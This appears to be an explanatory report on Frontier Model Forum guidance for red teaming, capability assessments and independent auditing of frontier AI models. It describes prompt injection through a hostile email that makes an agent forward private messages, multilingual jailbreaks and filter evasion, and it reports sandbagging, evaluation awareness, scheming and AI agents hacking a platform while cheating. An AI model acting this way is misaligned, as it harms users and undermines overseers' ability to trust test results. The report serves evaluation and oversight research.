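Relying mainly on prompts is also a weakness, because someone who steals the model can retrain it to stop refusing. By June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum was reporting that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, which can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It also described testing each safeguard alone and then all of them together, because safeguards that work separately can fail in combination.

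### Testing in other languages

If all of Heron's tests were in English, they could miss an attack that translates a forbidden request into a language in which Heron has had little safety training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual evaluations, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for CBRN and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English.

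The Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. A failure in another language may come from the model, the filter around it, or both, and each needs a different repair. In this second imaginary example, a firm sends Heron 100 harmful requests in each case.

| Case | Answers from the model alone | Answers the filter stops | Answers that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 9 | 1 |
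| Another language, weak filter | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Another language, weak refusals | 80 | 72 | 8 |

A firm that tested only the product would see eight harmful answers in the other language but could not tell whether the filter or the model's refusals were weak. If the model refuses as often as it does in English, the filter is weak and the firm should retrain it. If the filter still catches nine answers in ten, the model has hardly learned to refuse in that language and needs more safety training.

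The brief gives more detail than the 2024 recommendations about who should attack a model. It says native speakers should carry out the attacks, and for high-risk subjects the people who design and grade the tests also need to know about weapons or hacking. The Forum admits that such people are scarce. It wants testers to mix languages in one prompt, write a language in an unusual script and use local idioms, as a real attacker might. A firm might test ordinary capabilities in depth for only a few priority languages, but jailbreak testing should cover more, since an attacker can choose any language.

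Automatic judges are another source of error. The Forum cites joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The automatic judges' assessments differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum therefore advises firms to check a judge in each language before relying on it, and to report results by language instead of as one overall score.

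Marginal risk can also vary by language. If few people have written about a laboratory technique in a language, a search engine helps speakers of that language less, and the model may add more. Measuring this requires a separate search baseline for each language, which the Forum lists as future work.

### Testing agents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for a user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) is mostly about defending agents from attack. One of the main threats is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In the Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions that make the user's email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

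Such an attack doesn't fit neatly into the 2024 division between intended use and adversarial exploitation, because the user uses the product as intended and the attacker may never have an account. A red team that only typed hostile requests into the agent would miss the attack.

The Forum discusses defences at length, including a proposal that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. It says much less about adversarial testing, which appears only among the open research questions at the end. There it notes that many agent security issues "lack standardized benchmarks or adversarial testing methodologies". It suggests training systems against simulated attackers, and expects that doing so at scale will require better automated red teaming. It does not describe how to set up a red-teaming exercise, which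 tools to give the agent or how many attempts to allow the attacker.

Three months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) had asked the US government to help fill this gap. In a comment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, it called prompt injection an unsolved weakness. It recommended public investment in adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments, and in repeatable ways of measuring how well agents resist prompt injection. It also asked for general guidance on building and running agent evaluations, the kind of guidance the Forum writes itself on other subjects.

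### What the Forum leaves open

None of these documents specifies how many testers a firm needs, how long they should work, how much they should spend on attacks or what result counts as a pass. In December 2024 the Forum said it aimed to publish more briefs soon on topics such as "depth and frequency of testing". Nineteen months later, its list of publications included no brief on that topic.

In an April 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to match their testing effort to what realistic attackers could achieve with their resources. It also said that one kind of assessment currently takes between a few days and a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, but it did not present this as a minimum. In a June 2025 technical report, the Forum wrote that developers should verify that safeguards reduce risks "to acceptable levels", but it did not define "acceptable".

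The lack of a pass mark is probably the most serious omission, and the Forum has acknowledged part of the problem. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, it noted that several firms' thresholds depend on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. Developers have to judge for themselves what counts as significant, which may make it hard to compare organisations. If two firms both found the 20-point increase from the laboratory example, one could call it significant and add safeguards while the other released its model unchanged, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

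There are good reasons not to fix every number. Forty hours of red teaming may be ample for a small update and far too little for a model with a new kind of ability, and a figure chosen in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. But the Forum could ask each firm to set its own numbers before testing starts, so that nobody decides what counts as a pass after seeing the result. The Forum comes close to this in its April 2025 report, where it notes that some developers may write down their methods and scoring criteria in advance. It adds that this can be undesirable because design flaws often emerge only during the test. Since firms could record changes to a plan as they find flaws, this is a weak reason for having no plan.

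### What outside researchers ask for

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with participants from universities, government and companies. According to CSET (2025), the participants acknowledged that there were no best practices for red teaming. The Forum had published its early best practices for safety evaluations in general five months before the workshop.

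CSET wants organisers to make clear what an exercise is supposed to measure. If the aim is to test safeguards, it suggests always attacking a version of the model without them too. Otherwise, when a red team fails to get instructions for a weapon, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the model couldn't have given them anyway. The Forum's maximal capability and safeguard evaluations provide a similar comparison, but the two use different tools at different stages, so any difference in the results may come partly from the tests themselves.

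The Forum also suggests using better metrics, such as edit distance, which measures how much one piece of text differs from another. A firm could use it to compare the prompts that break successive versions of a model. If changing three words makes an old jailbreak work again, the fix was probably shallow. Edit distance is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, though, because finding the right three words might take a week.

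CSET agrees with the Forum about testing whole systems, and it recommends repeating tests regularly to track changes over time. It says more bluntly than the Forum that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none, so it regards a result as a snapshot under specific conditions, not an assurance of safety. CSET also wants people to be able to compare how well different systems were red-teamed. The Forum's guidance can't support such comparisons while firms are free to choose their own effort and pass marks.

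In a separate article on designing exercises, CSET starts with the threat model, because it determines which attacks are in scope and which answers count as harmful. The article also reviews 23 red-teaming and related tools, 18 of which can run tests directly on a model. More than half of those 18 use AI to judge the answers. The reviewer found no tool that explicitly provides for human scoring, and nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI scores are. CSET advises testers to ask whether a tool gives them the access a real attacker would have, whether they will adapt their prompts or use a fixed set, and whether the tool saves enough data to repeat the exercise.

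Practitioners seem to want similar information. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, by Ji and Shea-Blymyer, draws on interviews with 17 red-teamers, who agreed that a report should give the threat model, details of the method, the harms found and information that helps someone fix them. A firm can report these things only if it records them during the test.

An international network of ten government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers evaluations in general, including practical matters such as model settings, scoring criteria and logs, which affect whether two results are comparable. In a companion piece, the French institute advises evaluators with limited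 resources to decide first which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. A firm that followed this advice would set its own pass mark before testing.

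## How does red teaming fit into the Forum's capability assessments?

A red team may find that a model is good at explaining why experiments fail, but somebody still has to decide whether that makes the model too dangerous to release as it is. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's technical report of April 2025, describes how developers make such decisions. They run several tests of what a model can do in a dangerous field, then analyse the results together. Red teaming belongs mainly to one of the report's three types of assessment, the bottleneck assessment, where it supplies evidence alongside benchmarks and sometimes controlled trials.

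The report covers models' capabilities, and the Forum left the testing of safeguards to later reports. Developers mostly use capability assessments to find out whether a model could help people make CBRN weapons, automate sophisticated cyber attacks or do AI research by itself. In each field, they start from a threat model and choose tests that fit it.

### Three types of assessment

| Assessment | Main evidence | What a reassuring result shows | Time needed |
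|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Benchmark scores, compared with those of an earlier model | The new model is no more dangerous than one the developer already considers safe | Days |
| Bottleneck | Benchmarks, red teaming and sometimes controlled trials | At least one obstacle that stops attackers would remain | A few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold |
| Threat simulation | Controlled trials, or a model acting alone in a test environment | The model makes little difference when someone attempts a large part of the attack | The Forum gives no figure |

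A developer can use a relative capability assessment to decide which safeguards a new model needs. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than an older one that was safe without special safeguards, the developer can release the new model without them too. If the new model is about as capable as one that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards.

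These conclusions depend on the benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends ones that track a model's broader abilities and that the best models have not yet mastered. It also advises developers to prompt both models in the same way and check that the test questions were not in the training data. Developers should also find out whether a low score reflects inability or refusal, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is.

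Even a careful comparison can miss a new kind of ability. For example, a model that can interpret photographs of laboratory work might help a beginner more than its predecessor did, even if it scores lower on written questions. In such cases, the Forum wants experts to judge whether the new ability changes the risk. Benchmarks can also exaggerate danger because they don't account for obstacles such as restricted access to materials.

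A bottleneck is a step at which would-be attackers usually fail. The reasoning behind a bottleneck assessment is that an attack needs every essential step, so a model that can't help with one of them leaves the attacker stuck. This is a good argument if the experts have identified the right steps. In the Forum's example of how it can go wrong, experts agree that coming up with new biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that is bad at this could still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine a model that generates good ideas with one that is good at the practical details, even though a developer testing each model alone would find a bottleneck in both.

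According to the Forum, expert-led red teaming takes longer than automated tests but can probe complicated scenarios more deeply and give better evidence of real-world risk. Controlled trials share these advantages. The Forum doesn't say how a developer should weigh a red team's findings against a benchmark score when the two disagree.

In a threat simulation assessment, people or models attempt a large part of an attack, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Developers therefore don't have to know in advance which steps are the bottlenecks. The Forum considers this the most realistic method, but it warns that a negative result may come from a small sample or a badly chosen scenario. It also calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that developers might run them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, instead of for every release.

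The three types form a rough sequence, but developers may run them in parallel or go back and forth between them. Benchmarks are usually enough for models well behind the frontier, and only a model with no identifiable bottlenecks left would need a threat simulation. The last two types also overlap, since a controlled trial can be part of either.

### One imaginary model

Suppose a firm has trained a model called Curlew. In the firm's threat model, a small group with some scientific education but no laboratory experience wants to make a biological weapon. The firm has been selling an earlier model, Plover, without special safeguards for biology because it judged Plover far below its capability threshold.

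The firm first gives both models the same biology benchmarks. Curlew scores 74 per cent and Plover 60. This 14-point rise triggers a fuller assessment, because the firm decided before training that a rise of ten points would do so, a practice the Forum describes in its report. The firm could have stopped after the benchmarks if Curlew had scored lower than Plover, and a rise of two or three points might also have been acceptable, since Plover was so far from the threshold.

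For the bottleneck assessment, biosecurity specialists identify three obstacles for such a group: planning the work, obtaining materials and carrying out laboratory procedures. Curlew matches human experts on benchmarks of planning and advice on materials, but does much worse on benchmarks of solving problems in the laboratory. This evidence suggests that one bottleneck remains, so the firm could conclude that the risk is low.

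Then a red team of biologists plays the part of the group. Curlew's first answers about laboratory work are poor, as the benchmark suggested. But when the biologists describe what they see and ask Curlew to revise its answers, they become as good as an expert's, so the firm can no longer rely on the bottleneck. The benchmark didn't measure this improvement because it allowed only one answer per question.

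The red team has changed the firm's decision, but it hasn't shown that beginners could get the same help, because the biologists knew which details to describe and which answers to doubt. Under the Forum's scheme, the firm can now add precautionary safeguards, run a threat simulation, or do both, and it chooses both. As safeguards, it adds filters and gives Curlew to a few trusted customers. For the simulation, it recruits volunteers with no laboratory experience to attempt a harmless version of the work. Half of them use Curlew without its filters and half have only the internet.

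If the Curlew group does no better, the firm has some evidence that beginners can't use the model's knowledge, and it may decide that the filters are stricter than necessary. If the Curlew group does far better, the firm can estimate the added risk and check whether the filters reduce it enough. A result in between, such as 8 per cent of volunteers succeeding without Curlew and 12 per cent with it, is harder to act on, and the Forum's report doesn't say what the firm should do in that case.

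### How hard should testers try?

The firm nearly underestimated Curlew because it ran each benchmark question only once. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, and the Forum gives several pages of advice on it, mostly for bottleneck assessments. As in the Forum's maximal capability evaluations, the aim is to find out what an attacker could get from the model, which may be more than an ordinary user sees.

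A model's safety training can hide its abilities from testers. The Forum therefore suggests that developers keep "low-refusal" versions for testing only, with weaker safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous field. In April 2025, even attackers with few resources could get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak or basic retraining. As long as that is true, a test of the ordinary version will probably understate the danger. The Forum accepts that the case for testing low-refusal versions would weaken if models became much harder to jailbreak.

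The Forum sensibly advises firms to match their testing effort to realistic attackers, but this makes the test depend on a guess about who those attackers are. If a firm wrongly assumes that only amateurs are interested in its model, its testers will stop too early, and their results won't show the mistake.

The Forum recommends that testers find out why a model failed at a task. A badly worded prompt or a missing tool is easy to fix, so a failure caused by either reveals little about the model. A skilled attacker could sometimes avoid other failures, and some reflect a real limit on what the model can do. The Forum also recommends checking for odd patterns. If a model does very well on one task and very badly on a similar one, the test may be faulty.

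Testers should use the model that the firm will release or a very similar one. Some developers are trying to save time by testing a copy from partway through training, then using automated measurements to check that later changes were small. The Forum considers this method unreliable so far and reports that developers make cautious assumptions about how much a model's abilities might grow between the two versions.

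Besides letting results expire, a developer can leave a safety margin for better techniques that outsiders find after a model is released. For example, it might add safeguards when a model is close to the threshold but has not reached it. An expiry date is much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies if a later test goes badly. The Forum doesn't suggest how large the margin should be or how long results should last.

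### A real trial with 153 novices

The best public example of a threat simulation is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial closely resembles the biological example in the Forum's report, and the paper describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week.

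The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in. They then attempted five tasks based on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

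The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models having cut the success rate by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

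The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. When they planned the trial, they assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that with the low success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 per cent to about 12.

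Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little:

| Measurement | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of these differences, only the one in the last row was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a statistical model combining all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this combined analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

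The result is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI models from mid-2025 had turned beginners into competent virologists, far more than four people would have finished. But a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the models made no difference. The trial also tested only novices and mid-2025 models, so it provides almost no evidence about how much a model could help a trained biologist, or about the more capable models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

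It is less clear whether the trial overstated or understated the danger for novices at the time. It may have understated the danger because forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. More determined people might also have learned to use the models better, but the participants who used them most were no more successful at growing cells. The trial may have overstated the danger because every participant had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. The Forum had pointed out in April 2025 that trials of this kind remove some of an attacker's obstacles.

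The trial also matters for how developers interpret red teaming. The novices had access to OpenAI's o3, which had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and one of its researchers helped run the trial. One explanation Hong and colleagues offer is that experts can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, while beginners often can't. If so, an expert red team may find dangerous knowledge that a novice could not extract. Red teaming is therefore probably better at showing what a model knows than what a beginner could do with it.

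The Forum paid for the trial together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. In June 2025, the Forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that "an independent advisory board" would review the results before publication. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, sat on that board, which advised on the trial's design and authorised publication. Staff from all six member firms also helped design or run the trial. So the industry had some influence over a study of its own products, and it benefited from the main result.

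There are good reasons to trust the result anyway. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the analysis code is public. The funders had no authority over the design. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus, but they did not yet know which participants had used AI. The more serious worry is that a board that includes a funder could delay or prevent the publication of an alarming result from a future trial, though nothing suggests that this happened here.

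A threat simulation can also take a long time. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. This is close to the Forum's suggestion of periodic studies. METR adds that this approach works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

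### Applying the scheme to biology and cyber attacks

Three weeks after the April report, the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which applies the scheme to biological weapons. It found that all six member firms used roughly the same threshold in their frameworks, although the wording varied. A model crosses this threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The firms agreed less about models that help trained scientists, though several had a threshold for that too.

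The Forum lists five tasks for bottleneck assessments and suggests which kinds of test suit them:

| Could the model... | Most suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| generate or assess ideas for a biological threat? | Red teaming by biosafety experts; perhaps uplift studies |
| help someone acquire materials and equipment? | Perhaps uplift studies |
| help with design, for example by solving problems with a procedure? | Uplift studies |
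| help someone release a weapon? | Perhaps uplift studies |
| carry out biological research by itself? | Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks |

Red teaming is the Forum's first choice for only one of these tasks. That makes sense given the trial, since the threshold is about what non-experts could do and the red team would consist of experts. But uplift studies are slow and expensive, so a firm that followed the table closely would struggle to finish an assessment within a couple of weeks. The Forum says a firm should combine several kinds of evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, but that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

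The firms also measured "significant" help against different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. As a result, two firms could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions. A fixed year keeps the baseline from moving, but the Forum notes that it may become unrealistic over time and leaves the choice of baseline open.

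The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks uses two thresholds. The first, as with biological risks, is whether a model gives significant help to people with limited expertise, here with sophisticated cyber attacks. The second is whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help, which has no close equivalent in the biological threshold.

The Forum suggests starting with the amount of computing power used to train a model, as a rough sign of whether it needs testing. The developer would then compare the model with a reference model on benchmarks, much as in a relative capability assessment. For bottleneck assessments, the Forum again lists five tasks, including planning an attack, finding a previously unknown software flaw, and breaking into a well-defended target without help.

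Testers have more ways to assess cyber capabilities than biological ones, because a model can attempt a cyber attack itself. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model attempts a security challenge, such as breaking into a test machine, in an isolated environment. A cyber range imitates a real network in more detail and comes closest to a threat simulation. Neither requires months of work by volunteers. But cyber ranges may have no defenders, so a model's success there doesn't prove it could break into a company whose security staff were watching.

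Red teaming appears to be much less common than these exercises. The Forum lists more than 40 public documents that mention testing AI for offensive cyber risks and labels only two as involving red teaming. The list is incomplete, so it is only a rough guide to what developers do.

The Forum also describes red teaming in its chapter on safeguards. It says these testers need to know about both hacking and ways around filters, and should attack the system in the form customers will use. For example, they might disguise a request for attack code so that a filter doesn't recognise it.

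### What has changed since April 2025

The Frontier Model Forum expected its list of benchmarks to go out of date. The list included LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests related knowledge. By February 2026, METR was reporting that AI models outperformed experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies had used to help rule out risk. The April report treats expert performance as a natural threshold for bottleneck assessments, since a model that scores well below it has probably not removed the bottleneck. Once a model scores above that threshold, the benchmark can no longer help rule out risk.

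Such a benchmark may still be useful for relative capability assessments for a while. If one model scores 70 per cent and another 80, developers can use the test to compare them, even if human experts score only 50. But when every new model scores close to 100, the test no longer separates them. As more benchmarks reach this point, developers have to rely more on red teaming and trials, which take longer. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had listed no new edition of the April report among its publications.

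The Forum also discussed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In April 2025 it wrote that sandbagging without instructions did "not yet appear to be a significant risk". That was probably a fair judgement then. In January 2026, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, a summary by the law firm CMS of findings from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that models could sandbag when prompted but that there was still no evidence of their doing so spontaneously.

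Since then, models have become better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and this influenced a real choice, in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The audits examined the model's behaviour, so they don't show that it hides its knowledge of biology, but testers now have more reason to ask whether a poor result is genuine. The Forum mentions cross-checking a model's answers and examining its reasoning as early countermeasures. A red team might also help if it can make its questions look like those of an ordinary customer.

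The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the April report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is concerning enough to require more safeguards. Expert-level performance could serve as a threshold for a single bottleneck, but the results of a threat simulation have no similar threshold. If the trial's combined estimate is right and AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, a developer could not use the report to judge whether that increase requires more safeguards.

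One way to interpret such a number is to ask relevant experts what it would mean for the world, a method the Forum says researchers are exploring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an example. The forecasters predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Such estimates are very uncertain, and the firm behind Curlew would still have to decide how much extra risk it could accept. The Forum wrote in its cyber report that such decisions need input from policymakers and outside experts as well as developers.

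## What role do outside testers and public reporting have?

The firm behind Curlew chose its own threat model, hired its own red team and interpreted the results itself. It would also lose money if it found Curlew too dangerous to release. People outside a firm can check its conclusions by testing the model themselves or by reading what the firm publishes about its tests. The Forum's guidance covers both and explains in some detail what outsiders could contribute, but it lets the developer decide how much they see.

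### Three jobs for outside testers

In its August 2025 technical report, the Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessors three functions. They can check tests the developer has done (confirmation), use different methods to see whether the developer's conclusions still hold (robustness assessment), or help with the developer's own testing because the developer lacks expertise or staff (supplementation). Red teaming, which the Forum calls "adversarial testing", is mostly a form of robustness assessment.

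| Function and method | What the tester gets | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | A nearly identical model and full records of the original test, including prompts and scoring rules | Mistakes in running the test, biased scoring, results that depend on a prompt's wording | Flaws in the test's design |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Test specifications, scoring rules and statistical methods | A test that measures general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon | Mistakes in running the test |
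| Confirmation: holistic review | The developer's safety claims, its evidence and its criteria for accepting a risk | Gaps in the reasoning between the results and the decision to release | Safeguards that work less well in practice than on paper |
| Robustness: open-ended assessment | A representative model and existing documents, perhaps also a version with less safety training | Risks that the developer's methods overlook | Whatever the assessor's own methods overlook |
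| Robustness: adversarial testing | A model with realistic safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the rules on acceptable content | Ways around the safeguards | Attacks the testers don't think of |
| Supplementation | Enough information about the system to do the agreed work | Risks that need expertise the developer lacks | Errors in the developer's claims, which are usually outside the job |

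The choice of method would have mattered a lot for Curlew. An outside tester who repeated its laboratory benchmark would have got the same reassuring score. A methodology reviewer might have noticed, without using the model, that the benchmark allowed only one answer per question. An open-ended assessor might have found the hidden ability by questioning Curlew at length.

Replication usually focuses on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum admits that the access this requires is often hard to arrange, because the original prompts or infrastructure may involve trade secrets. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so even a careful replication may not reproduce the original result.

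In a holistic review, outsiders check the reasoning that leads from the test results to the decision to release. They look for errors such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, or assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks. They work from documents and don't run attacks themselves.

For open-ended assessments, the Forum mentions METR and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming (hiding aims its developer did not intend). The Forum also allows a developer's own staff to act as assessors, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the tests and built the safeguards. It is odd to include them in guidance on third parties, because they have the same employer as the people they are checking, though they could still find mistakes.

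CSET advises also attacking a version of the model without safeguards, which would help adversarial testers interpret a failed attack. But the Forum mentions a version with limited safety training only for open-ended assessments, where it "may potentially be helpful". The Forum also warns that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when far more people are attempting them.

### Who decides what outsiders see?

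The developer decides whether to use outside testers. The Forum recommends them "where appropriate", and says developers engage them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It suggests that some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that models near or above a threshold might also benefit from robustness assessments. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", while the developer protects sensitive property such as training data and model weights.

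How much information outside testers need depends on the question they are answering, and the developer has a large say in that question too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an independent review by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, according to the newsletter MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI's own account did cover training and described rising rates of complex cheating, which the training then reinforced. The outside reviewers had no mandate to check this. They were investigating an incident after it happened, but the same problem can affect tests before release.

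The Forum considers open-ended assessments most valuable when the model is close to release or already in use. MINT reports that Apollo Research argues this is too late to catch some kinds of scheming, because the signs may appear partway through training and disappear before the final version. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. It hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.

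The Forum has reasons for limiting outsiders' access to models. Outsiders might leak trade secrets or lose control of a model with few safeguards. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and few experts both know a field such as virology and can draw out a model's full ability. Assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The developer's staff also know the system better than any outsider.

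Security is a strong reason to limit outside testing, because the theft of a dangerous model could do more harm than an incomplete test. A shortage of assessors is a weaker reason, because assessors are unlikely to hire and train more people until developers commission more assessments. The Forum wants assessors to show "independence of judgment", but it doesn't explain how they can keep it when the developer chooses them and controls their access. It lists funding for assessors and rules for sharing their findings as future work.

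### A proposal for independent audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much larger role for outsiders. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because a careful test of one product can miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally.

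Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent safety audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch in January 2026. AVERI mainly aims to make auditing possible. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it was "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it planned some pilots.

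The proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months with several versions of a model, safety classifiers on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
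| 2 | Months, with some access to the model's internals, all safeguards removable, internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
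| 4 | Continuous, with inspections of computing hardware and facilities | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

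The proposal is much stricter about independence than the Forum's guidance is. A company's internal auditors would not qualify. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company, and audit firms would avoid depending on any single client for much of their revenue. Auditors' pay could not depend on the result, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen their inquiry when they found something unexpected.

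Companies could still protect their secrets, for example by letting auditors see sensitive material only on company premises. But if a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, whereas a refusal has no consequence under the Forum's guidance.

The two also differ on who receives the findings. The auditing proposal would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary was fair. The Forum names no required recipients, so a developer could keep a worrying assessment to itself and still follow the guidance.

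Brundage and colleagues accept many of the Forum's concerns, including that some information should stay confidential and that there are too few qualified auditors. But they point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms, and they argue that accreditation and training could enlarge the supply of AI auditors. This is a convincing reply to the argument about trade secrets but a weaker one on speed, since even a level 2 audit takes months, longer than many release schedules allow.

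Technology may remove part of the conflict over access. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The questions came from the unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark. According to MINT, the parties could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. The pilot did not improve public disclosure, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and no safety score was made public.

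AVERI took no payment for this work. It refuses money from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several, including five of the Forum's six member firms.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. Because the developers will still commission the audits themselves, the worry about auditors depending on their clients will remain.

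### How much should a developer publish?

Most people will never test a frontier model before its release, so they have to rely on the developer's account. In July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum recommended publishing some of a test's prompts or data and keeping the rest private. Outside experts could use the public part to judge whether the test was sound. The private part would be harder to cheat on and could not leak into the training data of later models, which might otherwise memorise the answers. Secrecy can also keep dangerous information from attackers.

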